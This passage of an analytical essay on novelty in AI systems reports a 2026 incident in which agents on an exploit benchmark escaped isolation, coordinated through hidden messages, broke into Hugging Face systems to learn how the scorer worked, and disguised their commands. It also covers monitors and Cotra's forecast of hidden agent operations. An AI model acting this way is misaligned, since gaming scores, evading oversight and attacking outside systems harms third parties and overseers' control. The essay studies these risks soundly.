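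A second language model read the records afterwards, without affecting the agents. It scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the run, and traced which notes built on which. The researchers also calculated complexity from vocabulary, sentence structure and how hard the text was to predict or compress. Four of the versions show how the measures diverged.

| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Notes per agent | Highly novel notes | Complexity |
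|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Encouraged to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Notes invisible once written | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

The version with plentiful food had five times the core version's share of highly novel notes. But its notes were simpler, and its longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the core version. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty alone isn't enough, because random variation, such as noise on a television screen, also produces it. The paper also requires persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity.

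The principle is sound, but the difference in run length weakens this comparison. The core runs lasted four times as long, so their chains had more time to grow. Their later notes also had more predecessors to resemble, which lowers novelty. The version with invisible notes doesn't resolve this, since agents cannot build on a note they cannot see. A comparison over the first 400 steps of each run would be more convincing.

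Some of what the agents wrote looks like a new level of organisation. They produced a shared wiki, schemes for sharing energy, orders to report to a "command hub" and manifestos against those orders. Nobody had asked for these, and the code does not refer to them, but the agents' language model had learned from human writing, which is full of wikis and manifestos. An observer whose model contains only food, agents and notes would have to add institutions to it, while one who thinks of the system as a society of people would find familiar kinds in a new setting. The designers also prepared for conflict by adding dominance to the personality traits, to offset the language model's trained tendency to cooperate.

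The paper uses a language model to interpret the records because the researchers, like Packard and colleagues, doubt measures chosen in advance. This helps because the model can write a free summary as well as fill in categories. But the researchers developed their categories from early runs and then fixed them, so the counts of cooperation, deception and hierarchy in later runs cover only kinds that someone had already named.

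### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of behaviour

Developers often know more about how capable a system will be than about what it will do. Similarly, the fitness curve for Lenski's bacteria held even though one population unexpectedly began to feed on citrate. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how it had predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been getting worse at a test of whether a model judges a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

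In 2022, a dispute began over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and sufficiently large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the score counts only completely correct answers. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the accuracy per digit improves steadily. On one large collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the reported jumps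 occurred under two all-or-nothing measures.

This was a good reason to doubt that something abrupt happens inside the models. The jump still matters, because a user who needs the sum needs all ten digits to be correct. Forecasters also have to choose a task before they can find a smoother measure of it, so per-digit accuracy helps only those who are already considering addition.

Since then, the most closely watched forecasts have concerned general ability. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR estimated the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR updated its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 to 89 days. A correction in March lowered the task lengths for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and later estimates from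 several organisations put the doubling time closer to four months. By May, METR considered any task length above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models.

Expert forecasts of AI ability have often been too low. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50 per cent. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

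These forecasters misjudged the speed of progress on an existing scale, so they could have been right without imagining a new kind of behaviour. Even an accurate forecast that agents will soon complete 16-hour tasks doesn't help predict what they will do in that time if the task is impossible.

### Evaluations as recognisers

An evaluation written before a model runs is a recogniser, the second of Banzhaf and colleagues' five ways of capturing novelty. For example, a software skills test counts solved problems, and a deception test counts answers that match its definition of deception.

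Such a test can miss something new in at least two ways. A system may reach the expected result by an unexpected route, as Ofria's organisms did when they appeared to copy slowly. Or it may also do something that the test doesn't record and that doesn't affect its score.

It helps to search more widely, by reading complete records or having another model flag anything strange. But what counts as strange depends on what the reader expects, and agents now produce far more text than people can read. Stepney and Hickinbotham had to write a definition of jumping after seeing a Stringmol program do it, and this is likely to be normal for evaluators too. An incident in July 2026 tested this expectation.

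### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to leave messages for others and later gained access to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

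Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs and for telling others to wait or stop. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. In this way the group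 reached results that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone.

Most of this effort went into deceiving the program that scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their score.

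These findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They covered only the period up to 13 July and did not verify OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents under investigation mainly as looking for solutions online, whereas METR found that they were mostly looking for information about the scorer.

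### What people had foreseen

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Researchers had described reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, long before the incident. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing program from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The company also says that all current frontier language models hack rewards to some extent, so it could have predicted that some agents would try to cheat.

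The agents' persistence also had a visible cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of these may have no solution, as ExploitGym's creators had warned. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents that should have been isolated had also communicated with each other before July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file, and by late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not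 understood what the messages meant.

*TerraLingua*, published in March, had already described language-model agents that coordinated through texts they left for one another, divided labour and issued orders. But those agents had permission to write notes and knew that others would read them. A reader could have learned from the paper how such agents might use a message board, but not that isolated agents would create one.

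So people had described most of the parts in advance and had observed some of them, but it seems nobody had predicted the whole. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists what she had wrongly assumed after the first public reports. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, the reports of notes to be partly a misunderstanding, and the attack to be a search for answers. She had not expected agents to sacrifice their own results for the group or to try to alter their own records. Her surprise is revealing because she studies such risks professionally, but she formed these assumptions after the incident, so they were not a failed forecast of it.

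### A new kind, or a known kind on a new scale?

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". On this reading, the collective was new. The evaluators had modelled the system as separate agents, each with a task and a score. To describe what happened, an observer has to add a group with a division of labour, its own rules, and projects that continued after the agents that began them had stopped running. OpenAI quotes reasoning in which an agent noted that it had drifted from its original task into work for the "swarm". Relative to the evaluators' initial model, the collective is transformational novelty in Taylor's sense, because it requires a further level of organisation.

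The other reading is that the agents were doing something familiar on a larger scale and with greater capability. They were trying to get a passing score, as reward-hacking systems have always done. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when they have a tool for it, and believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. An observer whose model already includes teams of agents and cheating on tests needs no new concept for a large team that cheats. Cotra's comparison can support either reading, because the agents in July had the same purpose as those in earlier cases but were organised differently. Six months earlier, she writes, a typical publicly known case was a single agent that altered a test or opened a file of answers.

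The choice between the readings depends on the reference model, as it does for the gliders in the Game of Life. It would also have affected what evaluators did. Someone who classified the May messages as "reward hacking" would have looked for agents with suspiciously good scores and missed the agents that were giving up their own scores to help others. For writing a recogniser, then, the collective was a new kind, even though each of its habits had a precedent.

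The record gives less support to the stronger claim that nobody could have foreseen the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, while the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data with one another, had risen sharply. Here too, a simple count would have missed a trend that a measure of seriousness would have shown, but OpenAI measured seriousness only after it knew what to look for.

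OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. No such monitor was running on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but it benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this type of behaviour. The company has also written an evaluation that measures how often models compromise infrastructure while they work on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when models run with the instructions and software that customers get. The monitor and the evaluation are both designed to detect a kind of behaviour that has already appeared.

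Cotra has described another kind of new behaviour before it appears. She expects that by early 2027, frontier agents will probably be capable of setting up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. She says less firmly that another jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could motivate them to attempt it. Evaluators can start writing tests for this behaviour now, but the tests would have to work on agents that may alter the records the tests rely on. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had disguised some of their commands as others.
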